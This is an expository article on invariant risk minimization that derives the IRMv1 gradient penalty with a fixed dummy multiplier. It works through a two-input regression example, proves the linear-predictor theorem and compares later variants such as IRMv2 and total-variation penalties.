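# The IRMv1 gradient penalty with a fixed dummy classifier

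## Environments, risk and the invariance constraint

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictive model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) formulates this as a constrained optimization problem. Solving that problem for a neural network takes too much computation, so the paper also gives an easier substitute called IRMv1, which adds a penalty term to the ordinary training loss. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's four inventors, described the evidence that it improves on ordinary training as limited.

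Photographs of cows and camels are the usual illustration of the problem. Most of the cows in a training set stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can classify nearly every training picture correctly from the colour of the ground alone, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture, against 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass varies with the place, while the shape of a cow does not, but this is visible only if the two sets are kept separate rather than shuffled together. IRM is an attempt to turn that observation into a training rule.

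### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An *environment* is one of several datasets that record the same variables under different conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, which share a task but differ in vocabulary and style. Environments can also come from different users, continents or years. X^e and Y^e are the inputs and the target in environment e.

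A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. For numerical targets the usual choice is the squared error. For class labels it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss in that environment:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

The expectation runs over everything the environment could produce. In practice one has a finite sample and takes the average over that.

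*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. It selects the predictor with the lowest average loss over all the training data, ignoring which environment each example came from. If the environments are the same size, this is equivalent to minimizing the sum of their risks.

There are conditions under which nothing beats it. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, grants that ERM is essentially the best one can do if the test environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, if average performance is the goal, and if one knows nothing else about the data. IRM is for a harder case, in which the model may end up working somewhere quite unlike the places that supplied its training data. The goal there is a low worst-case risk,

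$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where "OOD" stands for "out of distribution" and the set E_all contains every environment that could arise, including those from which nobody has collected data. The training environments, E_tr, are a small part of it.

### A regression with one stable input and one unstable input

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the difficulty with a regression small enough to solve by hand, and the same example will serve throughout. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, and a numerical target Y. Three lines generate the data:

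- X1 is Gaussian noise with variance s.
- Y is X1 plus fresh Gaussian noise with variance s.
- X2 is Y plus fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1.

All the noise has mean zero. The number s differs between environments, and the two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The task is to predict Y by least squares as α1·X1 + α2·X2.

When we regress Y on X1 alone, the best coefficient is exactly 1 for any value of s, because Y is X1 plus noise that is independent of X1.

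With both inputs the answer changes. Given X1, the only thing left to guess is the noise in Y. The difference X2 − X1 contains that noise, with variance s, plus the extra noise in X2, with variance 1. The best guess of the noise in Y is therefore the fraction s/(s + 1) of the difference. Adding this to X1 gives the coefficients

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad \alpha_2 = \frac{s}{s+1},$$

and both depend on s. A regression on X2 alone has the coefficient s/(s + ½), which depends on s too. The table puts in the numbers for the two training environments.

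| Inputs | Best coefficients, s = 10 | Best coefficients, s = 20 | Lowest risk, s = 10 | Lowest risk, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (always predict 0) | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

(In the last two rows the risk equals the coefficient on X2. That is an accident of giving the noise in X2 a variance of 1.)

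X2 is a *spurious feature*, meaning that its relation to the target changes between environments. It is also by far the better predictor in both training environments, so using it lowers the training loss. ERM on the pooled data behaves as if s were 15, the average of the two values, and gives coefficients of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. Its risks in the two environments are about 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses X1 alone.

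Whether relying on X2 does harm depends on where the model is used next. If only s changes, the harm is modest, and the ERM rule can even do better than the X1 rule. At s = 0.1 the ERM rule has a risk of 0.88 against 0.1 for the X1 rule, but at s = 1000 its risk is 4.8 against 1000. The serious failures occur when X2 itself is disturbed. If s stays at 10 but the variance of the noise in X2 rises from 1 to 100, perhaps because a sensor has worn out, the risk of the ERM rule rises to about 88 while that of the X1 rule stays at 10. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to the equation that generates X2, including setting X2 to a million, but limit the noise in Y. Over that set of environments, "predict X1" is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk. The causal motivation for IRM is that X1 causes Y whereas Y causes X2, and the way a cause produces its effect tends to stay the same when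 other parts of the system change.

In the table, the X1 rule has the same coefficient in both environments, but its risk doubles from 10 to 20 because Y is noisier in the second. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the loss of a truly invariant predictor can still vary between environments. IRM's invariance constraint requires the same classifier to minimize the risk in every environment, but the minimum risk can differ.

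### The IRM problem

To state this as a training objective, IRM splits the predictor into two maps. The *representation* Φ turns inputs into features, and the *classifier* w turns features into a prediction. The literature calls w a classifier even in regression. The full predictor is w∘Φ, which applies Φ and then w. In a neural network, one can think of Φ as all the layers but the last, and w as the last layer.

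A representation gives an *invariant predictor* if some single classifier on top of it is optimal in every environment at once. IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

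The sum on the left is the ERM objective, and IRM adds the condition on the right. The symbol w̄ stands for any candidate classifier, and "arg min" is the set of classifiers that reach the lowest possible risk on top of Φ in environment e. The chosen w must belong to that set in every training environment.

In the running example, if Φ passes on both X1 and X2, the best classifier is (0.091, 0.909) in one environment and (0.048, 0.952) in the other. No single w is optimal in both, so the constraint rules out this representation even though its risk is low. A representation that passes on only X2 fails for the same reason. If Φ passes on only X1, the classifier "multiply by 1" is optimal in both environments, and the total risk is 30.

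A representation that discards all information about the input also satisfies the constraint, because predicting 0 is then optimal in both environments. Only its high total risk, 60, rules it out. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, similarly warn that a random predictor's output has the same relation to the labels in every environment but is useless in all of them. The objective therefore needs the sum of risks to keep informative features, as well as the constraint to remove unstable ones.

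For the squared error and the cross-entropy the constraint has a second reading. If w may be any function, the best classifier on top of Φ is the conditional expectation of the target given the features. One w can therefore be optimal in two environments only if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e}) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every feature value h that occurs in both. In the case of class labels, Lopez-Paz writes this as a statement of conditional independence: to someone who already has Φ(X), the name of the environment gives no further information about Y. The condition leaves the distribution of the features themselves free. X1 has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and it passes all the same.

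The constraint applies only to the training environments, E_tr. A representation can satisfy it in two environments and violate it in a third, so invariance in E_tr implies invariance in E_all only under further assumptions.

### Two levels of optimization

The IRM problem is a bi-level optimization problem, meaning that it contains one minimization inside another. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) defines such problems as ones where solving the upper level requires first solving the lower level. In IRM, the upper-level problem is to find a representation Φ with low total risk, and the lower-level problem is to find the best classifier w for a given Φ. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the two levels as coupled through the lower-level solution, since the best w is a function of Φ.

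The lower level is also stricter than an ordinary training problem. As Yoshida and Slavakis note, IRM requires a single classifier that minimizes the risk in each environment simultaneously. For most representations no such classifier exists, whereas fitting one classifier to the pooled environments would always produce an answer.

When Φ is a neural network, training changes it in thousands of small steps. Each step alters the features slightly, so the classifiers that were optimal before it no longer are. Checking whether the constraint still holds would require fitting a new classifier to convergence in every environment. For squared error and a linear w, there is a formula for that fit, but for cross-entropy there is none, and the fit must be computed iteratively. Choosing the next step for Φ also requires knowing how the optimal classifier would shift in response to a change in each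 of the network's weights.

Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues describe one approximate method, in which each environment gets its own classifier, which takes K steps of gradient descent on top of the current Φ. The method then averages the classifiers and differentiates back through all those steps to update Φ. With two environments, ten inner steps and 10,000 updates of Φ, this requires 200,000 inner steps, plus the computation needed to differentiate through them. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of environments and to K, but a small K gives only a rough solution of the lower level.

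### The IRMv1 objective

IRMv1 does away with the inner search. The representation Φ now produces the prediction itself, so that it is the whole predictor, and all that remains of the classifier is a single number w that multiplies the output. Arjovsky and colleagues set this number to 1.0 and leave it there. The training problem then has one level:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1.0} \right)^{2} \right]$$

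The term R^e(Φ) is the risk of the model in environment e, and its sum over environments is the ERM objective. The number w is the *dummy multiplier*. It is fixed at 1.0, so it changes no prediction and is there only so that we can take a derivative with respect to it.

That derivative, at w = 1.0, is the *slope* of environment e. It is the rate at which the risk in that environment changes as all of the model's outputs are scaled up slightly. If the slope is zero, scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not appreciably reduce that risk. The *IRMv1 penalty* is the sum of the squared slopes over the training environments, and it replaces the constraint. Its derivation from the constraint starts from least squares.

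The *penalty weight* λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the risk. At λ = 0 the objective is plain ERM, and as λ grows, a nonzero slope in any environment adds more to the objective. The practitioner chooses λ before or during training. As Grunenwald and colleagues stress, the dummy multiplier is not trainable either. The gradient of the penalty passes through to the parameters of Φ, the only quantities that training adjusts.

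## How the constraint becomes a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues arrive at the IRMv1 penalty through a series of replacements, each meant to fix a defect in the previous formula. They work almost entirely with least-squares regression, where every quantity has a formula, and turn to other losses only at the end.

### A penalty in place of the constraint

The invariance constraint is either satisfied or violated, with no measure of how large a violation is. Gradient descent cannot use the constraint because it does not indicate which change to Φ would bring the classifier closer to being optimal. The constraint is also too strict for finite samples. If the best coefficient on X1 is 0.98 in one environment's data and 1.03 in the other's, the constraint, taken literally, rejects X1 even though the difference is only sampling noise.

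Arjovsky and colleagues therefore move the constraint into the loss:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \big[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, D(w, \Phi, e) \big]$$

Here D measures how far w is from minimizing the risk on top of Φ in environment e. It should be zero when w is optimal, positive otherwise, and differentiable in both w and Φ. The rest of the derivation is a search for a good D.

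### Distance to the least-squares optimum

Let w be a vector of coefficients, so that the prediction is the weighted sum w·Φ(x), and let the loss be the squared error. Two averages then determine the best coefficients in environment e. One is the *Gram matrix* of the features, which holds the average product of every pair of features. The other is the vector of average products of each feature with the target:

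$$G^e = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^{\top}\big], \qquad b^e = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\,Y^e\big], \qquad w^e = (G^e)^{-1} b^e$$

The formula for the optimum w^e requires the Gram matrix to be invertible. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and w^e.

The running example shows why this fails. Let the representation pass on X1 unchanged and X2 multiplied by a number c, so that Φ = diag(1, c), and let w = (1, 0), which predicts X1. At c = 0 the representation has discarded X2 and w is optimal. At any other c, a least-squares fit can recover X2 by dividing by c, so the optimum is w^e = (1/(s + 1), s/(c(s + 1))). The squared distance is

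$$\|w - w^e\|^2 = \left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

With s = 10, the distance penalty is about 83 at c = 0.1 and over 8,000 at c = 0.01, but it is 0 at c = 0. The Gram matrix has no inverse there, but w = (1, 0) is one of the optimal choices. The penalty grows without limit as the spurious feature fades from the representation and is zero only when the feature is gone, so gradient descent started at any nonzero c moves away from the correct solution, c = 0.

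By the formula, the distance tends to (s/(s + 1))² as c grows, which is 0.83 at s = 10. Arjovsky and colleagues say instead that it tends to zero, and Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021) repeat this in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*. Only the second coefficient of w^e shrinks to zero; the first stays at 1/(s + 1), well short of 1. The objection holds even with the limit corrected, because the penalty still falls steadily as c moves away from zero.

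Regularizing the least-squares fit does not help much either. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix before inverting it replaces the jump at c = 0 with a gradual rise to a peak. At s = 10, the penalty is 0.01 at c = 0, rises to about 2.8 near c = 0.3 and then declines towards 0.85. Training that starts beyond the peak still moves away from c = 0.

### Violation of the normal equations

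The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, which magnifies a feature that Φ has made small. The optimum also satisfies the *normal equations*, G^e w = b^e, which involve no inverse. Arjovsky and colleagues penalize the amount by which w violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\| G^e w - b^e \big\|^2$$

Each normal equation sets the average product of the prediction error and one of the features to zero. In the example, the error of the rule "predict X1" is the noise in Y. That noise is unrelated to X1 but part of X2, and its average product with cX2 is cs. The penalty is therefore c²s². At s = 10, it is 100 at c = 1 and 1 at c = 0.1, and it falls smoothly to 0 at c = 0.

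For squared error, this penalty is zero exactly when w is optimal among linear classifiers, whether or not the Gram matrix is invertible. It is a polynomial in the entries of Φ and w, so it is continuous. It is not convex in Φ, so it can have several local minima.

### The rescaling loophole

The new penalty depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by a number γ and dividing every coefficient by γ leaves the predictions, and therefore the risk, unchanged. But the Gram matrix gains a factor γ² and b^e a factor γ, so the violation G^e w − b^e is multiplied by γ and the penalty by γ². Training can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking γ towards zero.

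In the running example, the ERM rule with both inputs passed on unchanged and w = (1/16, 15/16) has a penalty of about 0.098 in each environment. At λ = 10,000 that adds roughly 1,950 to the loss, far more than the X1 rule's total risk of 30. Dividing the features by 100 and multiplying the coefficients by 100 reduces the penalty term to about 0.2 and leaves the total risk at 1.9, so the ERM rule again has the lower loss.

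The repair is to stop training w. For any invertible linear map Ψ,

$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi),$$

so Φ can absorb Ψ while w absorbs its inverse. A suitable Ψ turns any nonzero vector w into any other nonzero vector. The linear functions of the features are the same before and after the change, so a classifier that was optimal remains optimal. We may therefore pick one nonzero vector in advance, call it w̃, and search only for representations on which w̃ is the best classifier in every environment. Yoshida and Slavakis describe the same freedom as a scaling ambiguity: if a pair of classifier and representation solves the IRM problem, so does every rescaled pair.

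With w̃ fixed, a smaller Φ means smaller predictions. Shrinking the features of the ERM rule by a factor of 100 still lowers the penalty, but the risk term discourages it because the total risk rises close to 60, the risk of always predicting 0.

### From a vector to the number 1.0

If any nonzero vector works, then w̃ = (1, 0, ..., 0) does too. The prediction is then the first feature. Each of the other features still has its own normal equation but doesn't affect the prediction. Training can set these features to zero without increasing the risk, and their equations then hold automatically.

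What remains is a single feature f, which is the prediction itself, and a single condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X^e)\,(f(X^e) - Y^e)\big] = 0$$

Arjovsky and colleagues call this an apparent paradox because a test with one number replaces a test with a vector of coefficients. They prove that a scalar suffices for linear predictors.

### From least squares to any convex loss

For squared error, the slope with respect to the dummy multiplier is

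$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w f(X^e) - Y^e)^2\big]\Big|_{w=1.0} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(X^e)\,(f(X^e) - Y^e)\big],$$

which is twice the left side of the remaining normal equation. The normal-equation penalty is therefore a quarter of the squared slope. Khezeli and colleagues write out the factor of ¼, while Arjovsky and colleagues leave it out. It makes no difference to the method, because λ can absorb it.

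The X1 rule has a slope of zero in both training environments. The ERM rule has a slope of +0.59 at s = 10, where shrinking its outputs by about 1.5% would lower the risk, and −0.59 at s = 20, where enlarging them by about 0.8% would. These slopes add up to zero because ERM minimizes the sum of the risks, so scaling its outputs cannot improve that sum. The IRMv1 penalty squares each slope before adding them, so the slopes do not cancel and the ERM rule receives a positive penalty.

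The squared slope can be computed for any differentiable risk, not just least squares, so Arjovsky and colleagues also use the penalty with cross-entropy and other losses. If the model has several outputs, they multiply all of them by the same scalar, 1.0.

A zero slope shows that the multiplier 1.0 is optimal only if the risk is convex in the multiplier. The output w·f(x) is a linear function of w. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, and an average of convex functions is convex too. A differentiable convex function never dips below its tangent lines, so for any other multiplier v,

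$$R^e(v \cdot f) \;\geq\; R^e(1.0 \cdot f) + (v - 1)\cdot \text{slope}.$$

When the slope is zero, no scalar v gives a lower risk than w = 1.0 does. The argument holds for any f, even one computed by a deep network, because f stays fixed while w varies. Arjovsky says in his thesis that the argument fails if a nonlinear classifier, such as a small network, replaces the scalar. The risk is then generally not convex in the classifier's parameters, so a zero gradient may mark only a saddle point. He calls designing penalties for nonlinear classifiers a completely open problem.

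Convexity in the multiplier does not make the training problem convex in Φ. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, work out the penalty for a model that multiplies a single feature by a coefficient β. Up to a constant factor, its value in one environment is

$$(q\beta^2 - c\beta)^2,$$

where q is the feature's mean square and c is now its average product with the target. This is zero at the best coefficient, β = c/q, but also at β = 0, with a hump in between. Applied to X2 alone in the running example, the squared slopes in the two environments add up to about 0.7 at β = 0.97, about 470 at β = 0.5, and 0 at β = 0. A model that has already learned to rely on X2 sits in a shallow valley behind a high ridge. From the shape of the penalty, Wang, He and Cui predict that reliance on a spurious feature need not decline steadily as λ grows, and that it may drop sharply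 at large values. In a model that writes each coefficient as a product of two trainable weights, they found such irregular paths for IRM.

### Which steps are exact

Some of these replacements leave the set of acceptable predictors as it was, and others enlarge it.

| Replacement | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|
| Constraint → penalty with weight λ | Relaxes it; a finite λ tolerates small violations |
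| Any function w → linear w | Relaxes it |
| Distance to the optimum → normal equations | Exact; both are zero when w is optimal |
| Trainable w → fixed nonzero vector | Exact |
| Fixed vector → the number 1.0 | Exact for a model with one output |
| Normal equations → squared slope | Exact for squared error, apart from the factor of 4 |

For a convex loss other than squared error, a zero slope still means that the multiplier is optimal, but the size of a nonzero slope has a different meaning. With several outputs, using a single multiplier relaxes the problem further, because a linear classifier could rescale each output separately or mix them, while the dummy multiplier can only scale them all together.

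Kamath and colleagues prove that, for squared error and binary logistic loss, restricting the classifier to linear functions allows exactly the same predictors as restricting it to scalars. These include every predictor that is invariant in the full sense, but they can also include some that are not. Arjovsky and colleagues already knew of an example. If the target has a nonzero mean, a representation that always outputs 0 has zero penalty, although predicting a nonzero constant would be better. They expected the risk term to rule out such cases, and more generally to push Φ towards features on which the fixed classifier is optimal among all functions. They left open whether a non-invariant predictor could do well on both terms.

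Kamath and colleagues found one that does, in a problem with two binary inputs. The first input matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Among the predictors with zero slope in both environments, the one with the lowest total risk uses both inputs. Its output has the same sign as the first input, and its magnitude is 0.956 when the inputs agree and 0.294 when they disagree.

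In the 80% environment, the best output sizes would be 0.946 when the inputs agree and 0.385 when they disagree, so the model is too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second. The slope misses this because scaling both outputs up hurts the first case and helps the second, and the two effects balance. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would expose the fault. When Kamath and colleagues tested the predictor in an environment where the unreliable input matches the label only 10% of the time, its loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor. They used population risks, so more data would not have helped.

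### Weighting by the Gram matrix

Khezeli and colleagues return to the step where Arjovsky and colleagues removed the matrix inverse. The normal-equation penalty multiplies the difference w − w^e by the full Gram matrix before squaring its length. They multiply by the square root of the matrix instead:

$$D_{\text{Gram}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\|(G^e)^{1/2}(w - w^e)\big\|^2 = R^e(w \circ \Phi) - R^e(w^e \circ \Phi)$$

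For squared error, this is exactly the *excess risk*, the amount by which the risk of w exceeds the lowest risk possible on top of Φ. It has the same units as the risk, and rescaling the features doesn't change it, so this penalty doesn't have the loophole. The table compares the three penalties in the running example at s = 10, with w = (1, 0).

| Penalty | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 | Effect of replacing (Φ, w) by (γΦ, w/γ) |
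|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the optimum | 0 | 83 | 1.65 | 0.83 | divided by γ² |
| Excess risk | 0 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 | none |
| Normal equations | 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | multiplied by γ² |

The normal-equation penalty lies between the excess risk multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix and the excess risk multiplied by the largest. If a representation's Gram matrix has a very small eigenvalue, the penalty can therefore be small even when the classifier is far from optimal. At c = 0.1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.11 and the excess risk is 9.09, so the penalty of 1 is close to the lower bound. Khezeli and colleagues show that the Gram matrix is similarly ill-conditioned in a published counterexample where a non-invariant representation makes the IRMv1 penalty arbitrarily small.

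Their method, IRMv2, recomputes the classifier at each training step instead of fixing it. It uses the least-squares formula to find the w that fits the pooled environments best, then penalizes the excess risk of that w in each environment. This limits the method to squared error. The table also shows that the excess risk is the same at every nonzero c, because the refitted classifier always reproduces the ERM rule, with excess risks of 0.009 and 0.005 in the two environments. The penalty therefore gives gradient descent no slope to follow towards c = 0. The same is true of any invertible linear representation. The penalty can affect the representation only if the representation has fewer outputs than inputs or is nonlinear.

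The experiments did not settle which form is better. In one small synthetic task, modelled on the cows and camels, only IRMv2 did clearly better than guessing. Its error rates in two of the three environments were 0.35 and 0.23, against 0.50 and 0.42 for ERM. On another synthetic task, IRMv1 had an error rate of 0.22 and IRMv2 about 0.47. Average accuracy across four image benchmarks was 77.0% for ERM, 76.8% for IRMv2 and 75.4% for IRMv1. One benchmark contains coloured digits, and one of its tests reverses the link between colour and label. On that test, IRMv1 reached 63% accuracy and IRMv2 only 21% when Khezeli and colleagues used data from the test environment to choose the settings.

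### Absolute values and per-example slopes

Another proposal keeps the slopes and changes how they are combined. The *total variation* of a function is the total amount by which it rises and falls, which one obtains by integrating the absolute value of its derivative. Image processing uses it to remove noise: a penalty on total variation smooths out small fluctuations but tolerates a sharp edge, whereas a penalty on the squared derivative blurs the edge. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, treat the risk as a function of the classifier w and let w vary with the environment instead of staying at 1. Under some conditions, among them that the environments determine the distribution of w and that the representation is uncorrelated with the environment, the IRM penalty becomes the squared-derivative form of total variation. They then propose the absolute-value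 form:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \mathbb{E}_w\big[R(w \circ \Phi)\big] + \lambda \Big(\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\,\big]\Big)^2$$

With two environments, slopes of 4 and 0 give a sum of squares of 16, while slopes of 2 and 2 give 8, so IRMv1 penalizes a large slope in a single environment more heavily. The absolute-value form squares the average size of the slopes, which is 2 in both cases, so it penalizes both cases equally. Both penalties are zero only when every slope is zero, so the change affects the path of training and the compromises at a finite λ, but not the constraint. The absolute-value form also has kinks, for instance where one environment's slope passes through zero while another's does not, and Lai and Wang use subgradients to handle them. They argue for the new form by analogy with edges in images and with experiments in which it did better than the squared form.

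A fixed λ may not be enough to ensure low risk in the worst environment, and Lai and Wang argue that the weight should depend on Φ. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) implements this by giving λ its own trainable parameters. Training alternates between changing Φ to lower the whole objective and changing λ's parameters to raise the penalty. The slopes do not depend on λ's parameters, so the second step can only increase the weight, and the theory assumes a bounded range for the parameters. The adaptive version outperformed the fixed-weight version in most of their experiments. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies the absolute-value penalty with a variable weight to editing what a language model has learned about images and text.

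IRMv1 averages the slopes of all the examples in an environment and squares the result. Yoshida and Slavakis instead square each example's slope and then average, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution. They need this property because they combine penalties from several environments, some with negative weights, to imitate unobserved environments. They prove that their penalty is never smaller than the IRMv1 penalty, but it can be far larger where the target is noisy. In the running example, the X1 rule has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, yet its per-example penalty is 400 at s = 10 and 1,600 at s = 20. The ERM rule, which relies on the spurious feature, has lower per-example penalties of about 73 and 148, because the per-example form counts ordinary noise in Y as a failure of invariance.

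## What is proved for linear predictors

The derivation ended by replacing a vector of classifier coefficients with the number 1.0. Arjovsky and colleagues justify that step for linear predictors with Theorem 4 of their paper. The theorem gives an exact test, based on the slope, of whether a linear predictor is invariant.

### Theorem 4

Each input x is a vector of d numbers. A linear representation Φ is a matrix with d columns and one row per feature, and it maps x to the features Φx. The classifier w has one coefficient per feature, so the prediction is w·Φx, which equals v·x with v = Φᵀw. A linear predictor is therefore a vector v of d coefficients, however many features Φ produces. R^e(v) is its risk in environment e, and the gradient ∇R^e(v) is the vector of partial derivatives of that risk with respect to the coefficients of v.

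The theorem assumes that every R^e is convex and differentiable, which holds for linear predictors with squared error or cross-entropy. For a given v, there exist a representation Φ and a classifier w such that v = Φᵀw and w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment, if and only if

$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

The theorem also shows that the representations that work are the matrices Φ whose null space (the vectors z with Φz = 0) is orthogonal to v and contains all the gradients ∇R^e(v).

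The condition requires the gradient to be orthogonal to v, but not necessarily zero. In the running example, the rule "predict X1" is v = (1, 0), and its gradient is (0, −20) at s = 10 and (0, −40) at s = 20. Raising the coefficient on X2 would lower both risks, but if the representation drops X2, the classifier cannot raise that coefficient. It can only rescale v, and the derivative of the risk in that direction is zero.

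### The proof

The proof starts from the vectors v that a classifier can reach on top of a fixed Φ. These are the vectors Φᵀw for all possible w. If z lies in the null space of Φ, then

$$z \cdot v = z \cdot \Phi^{\top} w = (\Phi z) \cdot w = 0,$$

so every reachable vector is orthogonal to the null space. The reachable vectors form a subspace whose dimension is the rank of Φ. The vectors orthogonal to the null space form a subspace of the same dimension. One contains the other, so they are equal, and v is reachable exactly when it is orthogonal to the null space.

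Suppose that v = Φᵀw and that w is optimal in every environment. Then the derivative of each environment's risk with respect to w is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is Φ∇R^e(v), so each gradient ∇R^e(v) lies in the null space of Φ. Since v = Φᵀw, v is orthogonal to that null space, and therefore v·∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

For the converse, suppose that v is orthogonal to all the gradients. Choose any Φ whose null space is the span of the gradients. Since v is orthogonal to this null space, some w satisfies v = Φᵀw. The derivative Φ∇R^e(v) is zero in every environment because Φ maps each gradient to zero. A convex function has its minimum wherever its derivative is zero, so w is optimal in every environment. Only this last step needs convexity.

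The connection with IRMv1 takes one more line. The dummy multiplier w scales the predictor from v to wv, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w v)\Big|_{w=1.0} = v \cdot \nabla R^e(v).$$

The left side is the slope of the risk with respect to the dummy classifier, and the IRMv1 penalty is the square of that slope. A linear predictor therefore has an IRMv1 penalty of zero exactly when it is invariant with respect to linear classifiers.

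### One number and representations of different rank

A test of one feature can replace a test of all of them because the theorem is about the predictor v, and several representations can produce the same v.

To see this, suppose the running example has a second stable input. Let Y be X1 + X3 plus noise, with X1 and X3 independent, and let X2 again be Y plus noise. In the order X1, X2, X3, the stable rule is v = (1, 0, 1). Its error is the noise in Y, which is related only to X2, so every gradient is a multiple of (0, 1, 0). One suitable representation has rank 2 and outputs X1 and X3 separately, which the classifier (1, 1) adds. Another has rank 1 and outputs the sum X1 + X3, which the classifier multiplies by 1. Both make the same predictions, and the "one feature" of the second contains both stable inputs.

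Every nonzero v that passes the test can be represented with a rank-1 Φ. If Φ is a single row containing v, its null space is the set of all vectors orthogonal to v, which includes the gradients. Restricting the search to one feature and the multiplier 1.0 therefore loses no invariant linear predictor.

If the slope is zero in every environment, the theorem guarantees only that some representation makes v invariant, not that every representation that could have produced v does. For example, if Φ passes on both X1 and X2 and the classifier is (1, 0), the slope is zero in each environment, yet (1, 0) is not the best classifier on top of that Φ. Among representations that make v invariant, the highest possible rank is d minus the number of linearly independent gradients.

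### The zeros of the running example

Let v = (a, b), so that the prediction is a·X1 + b·X2. With squared error, the risk at noise level s is

$$R(v) = s\big[(a+b-1)^2 + (b-1)^2\big] + b^2,$$

and multiplying its gradient by v gives the slope

$$v \cdot \nabla R(v) = 2\big[s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2\big].$$

For a fixed v, the expression in the outer brackets is a straight line in s. It can be zero at two different values of s only if both the coefficient of s and the constant b² are zero. So b = 0, which leaves a² − a = 0, and the only common zeros are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Any two different noise levels, not just 10 and 20, give the same two zeros, and a predictor with zero slope at both has zero slope at every other s.

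| Predictor (a, b) | Slope, s = 10 | Slope, s = 20 | Sum of squared slopes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| (1, 0), predict X1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| (1/2, 0) | −5 | −10 | 125 | 37.5 |
| (1/11, 10/11), best fit at s = 10 | 0 | −1.653 | 2.73 | 1.90 |
| (1/16, 15/16), ERM | +0.586 | −0.586 | 0.687 | 1.875 |

The first two rows have the same penalty, but the X1 rule has half the risk of the other. The X1 rule has a much higher risk than the ERM rule. Its objective is 30 at any λ, while that of the ERM rule is 1.875 + 0.687λ, so the X1 rule has the lower objective only when λ exceeds about 41. At a given λ, a third predictor may have a lower objective than either.

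### One ellipsoid per environment

Setting a slope to zero gives one equation in the d coefficients of v. For squared error it is quadratic, and Arjovsky and colleagues describe its solutions as an ellipsoid. With the Gram matrix of the inputs written G^e and the least-squares optimum written v^e, the equation rearranges to

$$\big(v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^e\big)^{\top} G^e \big(v - \tfrac{1}{2}v^e\big) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v^e)^{\top} G^e v^e.$$

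The ellipsoid passes through the zero predictor and the environment's optimum, and its centre is halfway between them. The slope is negative inside the ellipsoid, where enlarging the outputs would lower the risk, and positive outside it, where shrinking them would lower the risk. An invariant predictor lies on every environment's ellipsoid.

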